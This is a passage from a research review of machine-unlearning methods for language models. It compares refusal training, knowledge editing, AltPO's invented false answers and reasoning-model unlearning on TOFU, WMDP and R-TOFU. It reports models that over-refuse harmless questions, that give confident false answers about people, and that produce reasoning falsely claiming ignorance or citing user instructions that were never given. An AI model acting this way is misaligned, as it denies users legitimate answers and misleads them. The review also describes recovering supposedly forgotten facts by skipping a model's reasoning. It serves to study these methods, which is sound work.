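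The retained authors are similar to the forgotten ones, but the method uses the whole retain set both to find the protected directions and to compute the retain loss. The high overlap may therefore not hold for similar questions outside that set. Ju and colleagues also tested the retained material in new formats, and their model scored 0.56 on multiple choice, compared with 0.39 for the next best method. They don't report a score from before unlearning, so how much unlearning lowered the score is unknown.

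Their other test used WMDP, the questions about hazardous knowledge, with the model Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64 to 27 percent, where guessing would give 25. Accuracy on harmless subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as college biology and genetics, fell only from 65 to 64 percent. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the test couldn't show whether the model would refuse questions on these harmless subjects.

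### Editing a fact into a refusal

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a trained model, for instance to update the name of a president. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Editing as Unlearning* that the new "fact" can be a refusal. The edit then changes the model's answer to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" to "I don't have an answer to that" instead of another author's name.

They tested five editors. ROME and MEMIT find and adjust the weights that seem to store a fact. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that also confines its changes to a null space, in its case to protect the model's other knowledge during long series of edits. GRACE looks up edited questions in a separate codebook, and WISE keeps its edits in a side memory.

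One of the methods they compared these with is called DPO, but the appendix of the 2025 preprint gives its loss as that of IDK fine-tuning with a retain loss. This continues the confusion that began with TOFU.

The experiments use 217 real-world facts from TOFU, which the models knew from their original training, and 400 questions from PISTOL, a dataset of invented sales and employment contracts that the experimenters taught the models before unlearning. The models had to forget 40 of the facts or 20 of the contract questions. Each table cell gives word overlap on the forgotten questions, then on the retained ones.

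| Method | Facts, Llama-2 | Facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama-2 | Contracts, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| IDK fine-tuning with a retain loss | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
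| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |

On facts, AlphaEdit was competitive with fine-tuning in both Llama-2 and Mistral, and WISE was competitive in Llama-2. But WISE nearly wiped out the retained facts in Mistral, and AlphaEdit severely damaged the retained contract answers in both models, so the results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that both editors "consistently perform well across all settings". GRACE forgot very little, and ROME and MEMIT broke the models. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit left an overlap of 0.52 on the forgotten facts, according to the preprint.

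Li and colleagues suggest that editing works better on facts because its inventors designed it for knowledge from original training. Another possible reason is that the contract questions resemble each other much more than a question about an author resembles one about a capital city. In the preprint, Llama-2 also had to forget 40 contract questions instead of 20. After either AlphaEdit or IDK fine-tuning, overlap was 0.01 on the remaining contract questions but 0.73 on real-world facts. Testing only on general facts would have missed the almost total loss on the remaining contract questions.

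These refusals could be too narrow as well as too broad, since rewording the questions brought back some of the forgotten answers. With Llama-2 and 40 facts, overlap with those answers rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for IDK fine-tuning.

ROME and MEMIT fail because each edit disturbs the weights further. Since many questions can share one refusal, Li and colleagues joined five questions into one and edited them together, which reduced 80 edits to 16. This wouldn't work for ordinary editing, where each question needs its own answer. Their score is the overlap on retained questions minus the overlap on forgotten ones, plus 1, so 2 is ideal and a broken model scores about 1. With the joined questions, ROME and MEMIT scored 1.62 and 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit at 1.64 and slightly better than gradient ascent with a retain loss at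 1.60.

Low overlap doesn't always mean that an editor produced a refusal. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago". Li and colleagues had the model write, for each question, a refusal that mentions the question's subject, and used these refusals as the new targets. Twenty people rated the resulting replies as more relevant to the question for both AlphaEdit and WISE. The new targets also made forgetting hold up slightly better when the questions were reworded. For WISE, however, the raters' trust in the replies fell by 0.23 on a five-point scale.

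### Costs and evidence

The experiments use different models, datasets and amounts of material to forget, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. The methods' requirements are easier to compare.

| | RULE | Null-space adaptation | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten material | A person's name and generated questions | Questions, old answers and a written refusal for each | Questions and refusals |
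| Retained material | Generated questions about similar people, with the original model's answers | The whole retain set | No retain set, though MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a sample of data to estimate typical activity in the model |
| Reported hardware | Four A100 graphics cards for half an hour per person | A800 cards, 300 training steps, no time given | One card with 48 GB of memory |
| Closest questions tested | Subjects related to the forgotten person | Retained authors, also used in training | Other questions about the same kind of contract |

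RULE suits a developer who has neither the original training data nor a retain set, but it depends on another model to write good boundary questions. Each of its runs on RWKU also removed only one person, which may be easier than removing several, since refusals on TOFU spread further with larger forget sets. Null-space adaptation removed twenty authors at once, but it had access to correct answers for everyone else in the dataset. Editing needs the least data and hardware, but it shows the clearest failures on near neighbours of the forgotten material.

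All these experiments measure harm to neighbours mainly by word overlap, which doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. RULE's drop of 14 points could therefore come from over-refusal, lost knowledge or both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues could have checked which by running their list of refusal phrases on the replies about neighbours, but they report only the overlap.

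## Plausible false answers in place of refusals

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO failed on TOFU because its preferred answers were stock refusals. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduces AltPO, which keeps the DPO loss but replaces the refusals with false answers that fit the question. A model that has to forget Tomas Ferrow might learn to prefer the false answer "She taught piano." to the true one, "She repaired clocks."

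### Where the false answers come from

Mekala and colleagues have the model that must forget write the false answers itself. Before unlearning, they show it a question from the forget set with the true answer and ask for another version of the answer with "alternate plausible facts that change answer details". They leave worked examples out of this prompt because they biased the results.

For each question they sample five alternatives, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. For the question about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, three of the alternatives are a florist and a chef, a dentist and a financial adviser, and an audiologist and a vet. The other two both give a chef and a scientist, so sampling can produce duplicates.

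AltPO pairs each alternative answer with the true answer, which is always the rejected one. The 400 questions in the 10 percent forget set give 2,000 pairs. The model trains on these pairs for two epochs, while the other methods train on the 400 questions for ten, so the amount of training is the same. AltPO also includes an ordinary retain loss.

The alternative answers can reveal the information they are meant to hide. When the model rewrote an answer about how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work, four of the five versions combined painting or art with writing. The model may have changed the wording more than the facts. Mekala and colleagues note that a model may follow the instruction badly, and suggest using a different model that never learned the forget set. The results were about as good when the original Llama-2, before any training on TOFU, wrote the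 alternatives.

### Why a stock refusal may be a harder target

Mekala and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is very unlike the model's normal replies to these questions. Learning to give one requires larger changes to the weights, which can damage the model's other replies. An invented answer in the model's usual style should require smaller changes.

DPO's loss function, which compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, gives a more precise version of this argument. If both answers start with the same word, that word's probability appears in both terms and cancels:

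$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{She taught piano.} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{She repaired clocks.} \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{taught piano.} \mid x, \text{She})}{\pi_\theta(\text{repaired clocks.} \mid x, \text{She})}$$

This loss therefore directly affects only the words after "She". If the preferred answer is "I'm drawing a blank on that one", the terms for the first word don't cancel, and training makes "I'm" more likely and "She" less likely at the first position. The answer about Ada Brenn's mother, which the model should keep, also begins with "She", so the model over-refuses if this change spreads to that question.

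Training on an invented answer may push as hard on a single word as training on a refusal does, since a model that has memorised "repaired" gives "taught" a very low probability. But the invented answer makes the model depart from its usual sentence in fewer places.

Mekala and colleagues didn't measure how far the weights moved, so their evidence for the argument is indirect. In their training curves, forget quality and utility were steadier under AltPO than under IDK-DPO.

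### Results on TOFU

Mekala and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on all three forget sets and averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Model utility, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.0002 | about $10^{-16}$ | about $10^{-20}$ | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| IDK-DPO | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
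| AltPO | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

AltPO has the highest forget quality in every column and keeps all of the original utility. Forget quality is a p-value, and two samples from the same distribution will often produce a p-value of 0.37, so once both methods have passed the test, the higher number is weak evidence of better forgetting. IDK-DPO's score on the 10 percent set also varied a lot between seeds (±0.26). The difference in utility is easier to interpret, and it was largest on the 1 percent set, where IDK-DPO had 0.52 and AltPO had 0.62.

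Surprisingly, IDK-DPO passes on all three sets. It had failed on the 5 and 10 percent sets in experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran a few months earlier on the same type of model. The length of training can't explain the difference, since both groups went through the forget set ten times. The choice of checkpoint can't explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues reported each method at its best point and Mekala and colleagues at its last.

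Tuning is the most likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues used one learning rate and fixed $\beta$ at 0.1. Mekala and colleagues tried three learning rates, three weights for the retain loss and four values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, for a total of 36 combinations. With a smaller $\beta$, training continues to push the model away from the old answer while it learns the refusal. In the earlier example, the weight that fell to 4 percent of its initial value at $\beta = 0.1$ would fall only to 81 percent at $\beta = 0.01$.

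In their search, Mekala and colleagues chose the settings with the best combination of model utility and forget quality. Computing forget quality requires a retain model, which a developer wouldn't have. So their results show that good settings for IDK-DPO exist, but a developer might not find them.

Results from untuned runs support this explanation. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran IDK-DPO on Llama-2 with a learning rate and retain weight like those in the earlier experiments. On the 10 percent set, IDK-DPO had a forget quality of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a utility of 0.05. AltPO had a forget quality of 0.58 and a utility of 0.56, although they reported its best seed and averaged IDK-DPO over five seeds.

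Mekala and colleagues also repeated the 10 percent test on a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. This time IDK-DPO failed with a forget quality of 0.009, while AltPO passed with 0.51. Both had a utility of 0.56. AltPO seems to work under a wider range of conditions, which may matter more in practice than its lead over a well-tuned IDK-DPO.

In a 2025 comparison also led by Dorna and Mekala, AltPO was only slightly better than IDK-DPO at forgetting, and the two were level on utility and privacy.

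### What each part of AltPO contributes

Mekala and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and measured the effect on the 10 percent set.

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Model utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training on five alternatives | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.63 |
| AltPO without the rejected answer | $3 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.61 |
| Supervised training on five alternatives, with gradient ascent on the true answer | 0.14 | 0.61 |
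| AltPO with one alternative | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| AltPO with two | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| AltPO with five | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| AltPO with ten | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The first two versions train the model only on false answers, and the model barely forgets the old ones. Ju and colleagues' training on refusals had the same weakness when it didn't include gradient ascent on the old answer. Training against the old answer therefore seems to cause most of the forgetting, whatever the model learns to say instead.

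The third version does train against the old answer, but with gradient ascent instead of DPO. It passes the forget quality test, but its replies are less coherent. A classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is not gibberish gave them an average of 0.50, compared with 0.95 for AltPO's replies.

A model trained on a single false answer tends to repeat it with confidence, and training on more alternatives reduces this confidence. Mekala and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to its own replies to forget-set questions. It was 0.99 before unlearning, 0.87 after AltPO with one alternative, 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. Several alternatives may also bring the model's truth ratios closer to the retain model's. For example, training on five different invented professions for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father may make professions in general more likely, including those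 in the test, rather than just one false answer.

Adding more alternatives doesn't always help, though. Forget quality dropped from 0.74 to 0.25 when the number of alternatives rose from five to ten, but both values pass, so the drop may not mean much. The source of the alternatives also matters. A single alternative from the original Llama-2 gave a forget quality of 0.44, compared with 0.06 for one from the model that knew the facts.

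### Testing for gibberish

Forget quality depends on prewritten sentences, so a model can pass while producing nonsense. In an IDK-DPO example from Mekala and colleagues, the model was asked about the profession of Elvin Mammadov's father, a paramedic, and replied "hh alloof. hopefully." They worry that such replies make a model less useful and also show outsiders that someone has tampered with its knowledge of a subject.

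They therefore designed a test of whether text quality distinguishes the unlearned model from the retain model. Both models answer every question in the forget set, and the gibberish classifier, a small language model that anyone can download, scores each reply. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used for forget quality then compares the two sets of scores.

| Model, 10% forget set | p-value | Average probability of clean text |
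| --- | --- | --- |
| Retain model | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Before unlearning | 0.0002 | 0.93 |
| IDK-DPO | about $10^{-26}$ | 0.68 |
| AltPO | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The model in the second row, tested before unlearning, failed even though it wrote normal sentences and a separate language model judged all its replies to be sensible. With 400 replies per model, the test can detect small differences in style that have nothing to do with gibberish, so the p-values should be interpreted with care.

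IDK-DPO's results on the 1 percent set are another example. Its replies were as clean as the retain model's on average (0.95 and 0.94), and the judge accepted all of them, but the p-value was about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. Stock refusals probably get a different range of scores from full sentences about an author's life, even if both are good English. On the 10 percent set, the low average shows that IDK-DPO did produce a lot of broken text, which the p-value alone couldn't have shown.

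The choice of settings may have caused some of that broken text. The 2024 search did not factor in how readable the replies about forgotten authors were. When Dorna and colleagues tuned IDK-DPO a year later, they included fluency in their utility score, measured with the same gibberish classifier. IDK-DPO scored 0.95, the harmonic mean of fluency and model utility, so its fluency must have been at least 90 percent of the original. Their model was smaller and newer, so the comparison is not exact. AltPO stayed fluent on Llama-2 even though its settings came from the same 2024 search.

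A gibberish classifier also doesn't measure whether a reply is true or answers the question. AltPO's models sometimes changed a person's name slightly between the question and the reply. To catch this, Mekala and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to mark each reply as acceptable only if it was coherent and consistent with the question. Coherent refusals counted as acceptable. On the 10 percent set, 86 percent of AltPO's replies were acceptable, compared with 65 percent of IDK-DPO's. IDK-DPO did better on the 1 percent set, where all of its replies were acceptable, compared with 83 percent of AltPO's.

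An unlearned model can pass this test and still differ from the retain model in other ways. AltPO did as badly as IDK-DPO against the membership inference attacks that Dorna and colleagues used. On Llama-3.2-3B, AltPO even failed the gibberish test, with a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, though its text was still much cleaner than IDK-DPO's (0.89 for AltPO, 0.46 for IDK-DPO).

### False answers and refusals about real subjects

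Most comparisons between AltPO and IDK-DPO use TOFU, including a recent one in *AI Engram* (2026). In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compared false answers with refusals on real subjects. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, is for vision-language models, which accept both text and images. It covers 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models already recognise by name and from pictures.

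For DPO, each family of models wrote its own training passages from facts in Wikidata, a public database. A true passage about Taylor Swift, for example, gives her birthplace as West Reading, Pennsylvania. DPO treats the true passage as the rejected answer and a version with facts like this one changed as the preferred answer. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also used supervised training on questions paired with refusals such as "I don't know", which amounts to IDK fine-tuning.

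The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly after training that changed all its weights. Unlearning and testing both used text for the text columns and pictures with text for the image columns.

| Method | Forgotten subjects, text | Retained subjects, text | Forgotten subjects, images | Retained subjects, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
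| DPO with false passages | 58.9 | 71.6 | 56.0 | 70.8 |
| Supervised refusals | 52.9 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 69.9 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 67.4 | 45.2 | 66.1 |

Refusal training left accuracy on the forgotten subjects 3 to 7 points lower than DPO with false passages did, but it also left accuracy on the retained subjects 1 to 2 points lower. Both differences appeared in all eight combinations of training method and input type that Liu and colleagues tried on this model. They consider refusal training the best compromise of the methods they tested.

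On TOFU, by contrast, IDK fine-tuning had caused little forgetting and sometimes made the model refuse almost everything. It may have done better here partly because it trained on refusals to questions and the test also consisted of questions, while DPO trained on whole passages. A model could learn to refuse questions about Taylor Swift's birthplace while retaining the fact, and a test that counts correct answers would record this as forgetting.

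The comparison also changes both the loss function and the preferred answer. Including IDK-DPO would have separated their effects, but it wasn't among the methods. It also isn't clear that the models learned to give false answers. In Liu and colleagues' example about Taylor Swift's birthplace, the fully trained DPO model replied "I do not know" to the text question, though its training passages contained no such reply.

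Neither DPO nor refusal training carried over well from text to images. When given a picture of a forgotten subject instead of a name, the model still answered 75.8 percent of the questions correctly after DPO training on text and 72.6 percent after refusal training.

### Preferring a distribution instead of an answer

Qin and colleagues think preferences should be stated over next tokens rather than whole answers. A question has endlessly many possible replies, and writing good alternatives takes a carefully designed prompt or knowledge of the subject, whereas the model chooses each token from a finite vocabulary. Their method, DiPO, builds its preferred and rejected targets from the model's own next-token probabilities. It lowers the scores of the tokens the model currently rates highest to get the preferred distribution, and raises them to get the rejected one. A loss similar to DPO's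 then moves the model towards the first and away from the second, and does the reverse on the retain set. On the 10 percent set, DiPO's forget quality was 0.86, compared with 0.58 for AltPO in the same experiments, with utilities of 0.57 and 0.56. Both methods pass, so this is better evidence that written alternatives are unnecessary than that they are harmful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that DiPO doesn't avoid false answers either. It also can't identify which tokens carry the fact. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in (the true answer is English), their model replied that her earlier works were in English and her newest are typically in Chinese, which they count as successful forgetting.

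### The objection that invented answers misinform

AltPO trains a model to say false things about people. This is harmless for TOFU's invented authors, but a real person who asked to be forgotten might find that the model now gets their profession or parents wrong. Such a reply fails the formal definition of honest unlearning that Gu and colleagues propose. With a refusal, the reader at least knows that the model has no answer, though refusals may also help outsiders identify the removed topics.

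Jin and colleagues tried a similar form of DPO on RWKU, using invented facts about celebrities. According to Mekala and colleagues, this also made models hallucinate about people they weren't supposed to forget, and AltPO includes a retain loss to prevent that.

The retain loss doesn't completely prevent false answers about authors in the retain set. Qin and colleagues asked a model trained with AltPO to name a true crime author from Santiago, Chile, who was in that set. The right answer was Jaime Vasquez, but the model answered Luis Marcelo Garcia. It also gave the wrong title for another retained author's latest book. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is, and NPO made similar mistakes on the same questions. But such mistakes are harder for a user to notice than over-refusal, because a wrong name, unlike "I'm not sure", gives the user no reason to look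 elsewhere.

Mekala and colleagues reply first that training on several alternatives leaves the model uncertain, and a developer can use that uncertainty to filter out the false answers. Some systems already withhold answers when a model's confidence falls below a set level. By this measure, AltPO is less misleading than perfect unlearning would be. AltPO's model gave its own answers about the forgotten authors a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the retain model.

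They didn't test such a filter, and it might not be easy to build. Suppose a ten-token sentence about someone's father contains nine routine tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and a profession with a probability of 0.2, because five professions are equally likely. The geometric mean for the sentence is still 0.81, so a filter would have to check the profession's own probability to detect the uncertainty. Without a filter, the user sees no sign of it. Mekala and colleagues generated replies by always taking the most likely token, and the replies claimed without hedging that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father "was a well-known actor" and her mother "a dedicated military officer". A filter also doesn't help people who download the model's weights and run it themselves.

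Their second reply is that AltPO only removes the information, and that how a model should behave afterwards is a separate question. They leave open whether it should say "I don't know" or hallucinate like a retain model, and suggest that developers then train the behaviour they want. This is reasonable if AltPO does remove the facts, because the model would then be correct to say it doesn't know. But teaching it to say so would mean refusal training on the same questions, and none of these experiments tested whether that would bring back over-refusal.

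## Refusals in models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. A fact the model was trained to forget can therefore appear in the reasoning as well as in the answer. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that Tomas Ferrow's mother repairs clocks, then answer "I don't know" to the question about her.

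If $c$ is the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the probability of the whole reply is a product of two factors:

$$\pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

Refusal training can change what the model writes as reasoning, what it answers after a given piece of reasoning, or both.

### How R-TOFU added reasoning to TOFU

*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) adds reasoning to all 4,000 of TOFU's question-answer pairs. TOFU's questions are about invented writers, so Yoon and colleagues took the reasoning style from questions about real ones. GPT-4o reworded each TOFU question to ask about one of 200 well-known writers, and DeepSeek-R1 answered the reworded questions. GPT-4o then wrote reasoning for each original question and its invented answer, using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the real writer as a style example.

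The forgotten fact can appear many times in such a text. In the response to a question about which award Xin Lee Williams won for *The City That Crumbled*, the Northern Star Award appears in every reasoning step but the first, and again in the answer.

Yoon and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model, on this data. They then compared three versions of IDK fine-tuning, which they, like Maini and colleagues, call "Preference Optimization". The examples below are invented.

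| Version | Reasoning in the training example | Answer in the training example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer IDK | "Ferrow grew up above a workshop where his mother repaired clocks, so that was her job." | "I don't know." |
| Direct IDK | "I don't know that." | "I don't know." |
| Reasoned IDK | "Tomas Ferrow... is he a novelist? I can't place him, and without knowing the family I can't work out her job." | "I don't know." |

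Answer IDK keeps the original reasoning text and excludes it from the loss, so training changes only the second factor, the answer given the reasoning. The other two versions train both factors.

### Scores for the three versions

The table gives the separate scores for forgetting 1 percent of the authors, then the averages for all three forget sets.

| Version | Utility | Answer forgetting | Reasoning forgetting | Average, 1% | Average, 5% | Average, 10% |
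| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.5597 | 0.4737 | 0.3292 |
| Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.4818 | 0.4210 | 0.3860 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.6045 | 0.4758 | 0.4002 |

The average is the mean of the other three scores. Utility combines word overlap, similarity in meaning, agreement with the correct answer and token variety on questions outside the forget set. Answer forgetting uses the first three measures on the forget set, reversed so that higher scores mean more forgetting. For reasoning forgetting, Yoon and colleagues match each step of the original reasoning with the most similar step in the new reasoning, because a model can keep every step but change the order. They also use GPT-4o to rate how much of the fact the reasoning still contains.

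With a plain mean, Answer IDK ranks second on the 1 percent set even though it leaves the model's reasoning almost unchanged. A harmonic mean, which Yoon and colleagues use for each of the three component scores, would rank it last at 0.20, behind Direct IDK at 0.44 and Reasoned IDK at 0.60.

Reasoned IDK stays first on the larger sets, but its lead on the 5 percent set is only 0.002, and on the 10 percent set Direct IDK overtakes Answer IDK. Part of the decline may come from the stopping rule. Yoon and colleagues trained for up to five passes and reported results from the last pass where utility was still at least 0.6. Reasoned IDK reached that limit soonest, after two passes on the smaller sets and one on the largest, when the learning rate had just finished warming up. On the largest set, three gradient-ascent methods applied to the reasoning alone did better, averaging about 0.45.

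### Retests

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, found that training on R-TOFU had severely damaged the other abilities of the model that Yoon and colleagues released as the starting point for unlearning. The model scored zero on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 0.62 before that training. R-TOFU's utility score did not reflect this damage because it includes no arithmetic.

Li and colleagues trained a sounder starting model and repeated the comparison. All three versions scored zero on GSM8K and about 23 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. These scores, and NPO's, are very close to those of the released model they had rejected. They report using their own model throughout, but the resemblance is odd enough that it leaves it uncertain whether the refusals caused the low scores.

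By Yoon and colleagues' formula, Direct IDK would have the highest average on the 1 percent set in this retest, at 0.68, ahead of Reasoned IDK at 0.60 and Answer IDK at 0.57. Both its forgetting scores were above 0.9 but its utility was only 0.21, which shows that a plain mean can favour a model that has become nearly useless.

Li and colleagues also tested two reasoning models on real people the models had learned about in ordinary training, which avoids the problem with the starting model. They used 260 questions, half to forget and half to retain. A language model judged whether the answers were correct and scored from 0 to 1 how much the reasoning leaked.

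| Method | Llama: forgotten, correct | Llama: leak in reasoning | Llama: retained, correct | Qwen: forgotten, correct | Qwen: leak in reasoning | Qwen: retained, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Answer IDK | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Direct IDK | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
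| CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

All three refusal versions seriously damaged answers to the retained questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. Reasoned IDK was also unpredictable. With it, the Llama model kept more than half of the answers it was meant to forget, and the Qwen model answered none of the retained questions correctly.

CiPO, the method the paper proposes, resembles AltPO. The model generates a false answer and then writes reasoning that leads to it. Training makes this response more likely relative to the model's current reply, which is sampled again each round. CiPO preserved the retained answers far better, but the model's reasoning still leaked a good deal of the information meant to be forgotten. The objection that false answers misinform people is also stronger when the model supplies an argument for them.

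In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) classified the replies that R-TOFU's released model gave after unlearning with Reasoned IDK. Their percentages imply that it gave a coherent refusal to 20 of the 40 questions in the smallest forget set, 8 of 200 in the next and 28 of 400 in the largest. Most answers on the two larger sets still contained the forgotten fact. Maccoby and Wang used the same stopping rule as Yoon and colleagues, so longer training might have produced more refusals while lowering utility further.

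Maccoby and Wang also criticise R-TOFU's measure of reasoning forgetting. A reply of a thousand full stops scores well because it resembles none of the original steps, whereas reasoning that restates the question before refusing loses points for resembling them. This bias works against Reasoned IDK, so it can't explain that method's lead in the original comparison.

Their alternative leaves the model unchanged. A small classifier checks the reasoning for leaks. At the first leak, the method cuts the reasoning off and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal. The method produced a coherent refusal to every forget-set question, but the facts remain in the weights.

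### Skipping the reasoning

A user who controls how the model generates text can set the contents of the reasoning section before the model starts. Yoon and colleagues tested two methods of doing this on the 1 percent task. ZeroThink leaves the section empty, and LessThink fills it with a short statement that the model can answer without thinking much.

With ordinary generation, word overlap with the forgotten answers fell steadily during training for most methods. It fell more slowly under ZeroThink and LessThink, which skip or shorten the reasoning, and sometimes ended higher than under ordinary generation. According to Yoon and colleagues, a model trained with Direct IDK seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth pass, yet still gave many of the answers when its reasoning was skipped or shortened. "Everything" is hard to reconcile with their own answer-forgetting score of 0.34 for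 that pass, but the important result is the gap between ordinary generation and generation with less or no reasoning.

The two factors suggest an explanation. Direct IDK trains the model to refuse in its answer only after it has refused in its reasoning. When the reasoning section is empty, the model has to answer in a context that neither Direct IDK nor Reasoned IDK included in training, and there the old answer may still be the most likely one.

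A test that generates answers in only one way can therefore make a fact seem forgotten when the model can still produce it in another way. Skipping the reasoning requires no further training, so anyone running an open model can do it. Changing the question can also recover facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that supposedly forgotten facts leaked through questions that required other chains of reasoning.

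### TRU: teaching a model to reason about what to refuse

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU) in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*. They taught ordinary language models to reason before refusing, and added special markers to separate the reasoning from the answer.

TRU trains a model on reasoning and refusals written by DeepSeek's reasoning model. To write each one, DeepSeek's model receives an item from the forget set and an instruction to decline, explain why, and offer another topic. The instruction also names the scope of the unlearning, such as "author profile" for TOFU. TRU adds gradient ascent on the old answer and a retain loss, each with a tenth of the weight given to the loss on the reasoning and refusals.

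The reasoning is meant to help the model learn where the scope ends, so that it refuses rephrased questions within the scope and answers questions outside it. To test this, Liao and colleagues widened the scope in the instruction from "author profile" to "personal information". The model then refused to give the first iPhone's release date, on the grounds that it was personal information. With the narrower scope, it chose 2007. Its answers to general questions scored 4.2 out of 10 for specificity with the narrow scope and 2.3 with the wide one.

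The reasoning seemed to limit over-refusal. When Liao and colleagues trained on the same kind of refusals without it, specificity on general questions fell from 2.6 to 0.15 after unlearning hazardous biology, and from 3.7 to 0.3 after unlearning 5 percent of TOFU. When asked about a term in Tendai Buddhism, the model trained without reasoning refused, claiming that the text contained sensitive information about pathogens, while the model trained with reasoning attempted an answer.

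How well TRU performs depends on the scoring. Liao and colleagues had a language model rate replies to hazardous questions on how well they avoided the subject, refused clearly and suggested another topic. TRU averaged 7.0 out of 10 on biology, and RMU, which scrambles internal representations, averaged 1.9. But the instruction to DeepSeek specified these same qualities, and a plain "I don't know" loses points for offering no alternative. RMU did better on the usual multiple-choice tests, reducing accuracy on hazardous biology to 31 percent, compared with 33 for TRU, and keeping 57 percent on MMLU, compared with 46.

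The TOFU results need even more care because Liao and colleagues measured successful refusal on questions about real authors. When the model refuses to say which actress Arthur Miller married, they present the refusal as a success, but Maini and colleagues would have counted it as damage. TRU's scope control also seems to weaken badly as the forget set grows. Specificity on world facts fell from 8.6 before unlearning to 4.2, 3.7 and then 1.2 with the largest forget set, compared with 6.8 after NPO on that set.

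### A report of ignorance or a longer template

Reasoned IDK produces text in which a model appears to search its memory and find nothing. There is little reason to believe this account, given how Yoon and colleagues made the training examples. GPT-4o wrote them from the question alone, with instructions to make the reasoning "look as if a language model is genuinely trying to reason" and failing. GPT-4o had no access to the model being trained, which still knew the answers at that point. In the example about Xin Lee Williams, the final answer is that the award "hasn't been included in my training data", which is false.

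Such text could still become true if training removed the fact. But with Reasoned IDK, Li and colleagues' Qwen model gave almost no correct answers, even about material it was meant to retain. A fair amount of the material it was meant to forget still appeared in its reasoning, so the refusals evidently didn't match what the model knew.

In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored models' reasoning and answers separately for refusal after refusal training on R-TOFU. The two scores were only weakly related, though they should rise together if the reasoning led to the refusal. The method the researchers describe leaves the reasoning unconstrained, which fits Answer IDK better than Reasoned IDK, so the result is weaker evidence about Reasoned IDK.

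Most of TRU's refusals withhold the answer without indicating whether the model knows it. The reasoning before them includes claims about the conversation, some plainly copied from the training targets. When asked what a "rescue system" for RNA viruses is for, a TRU model reasoned that "the user's instruction clearly states" that it should deny harmful biological information. The user had given no such instruction, but DeepSeek had received one when it wrote the training examples.

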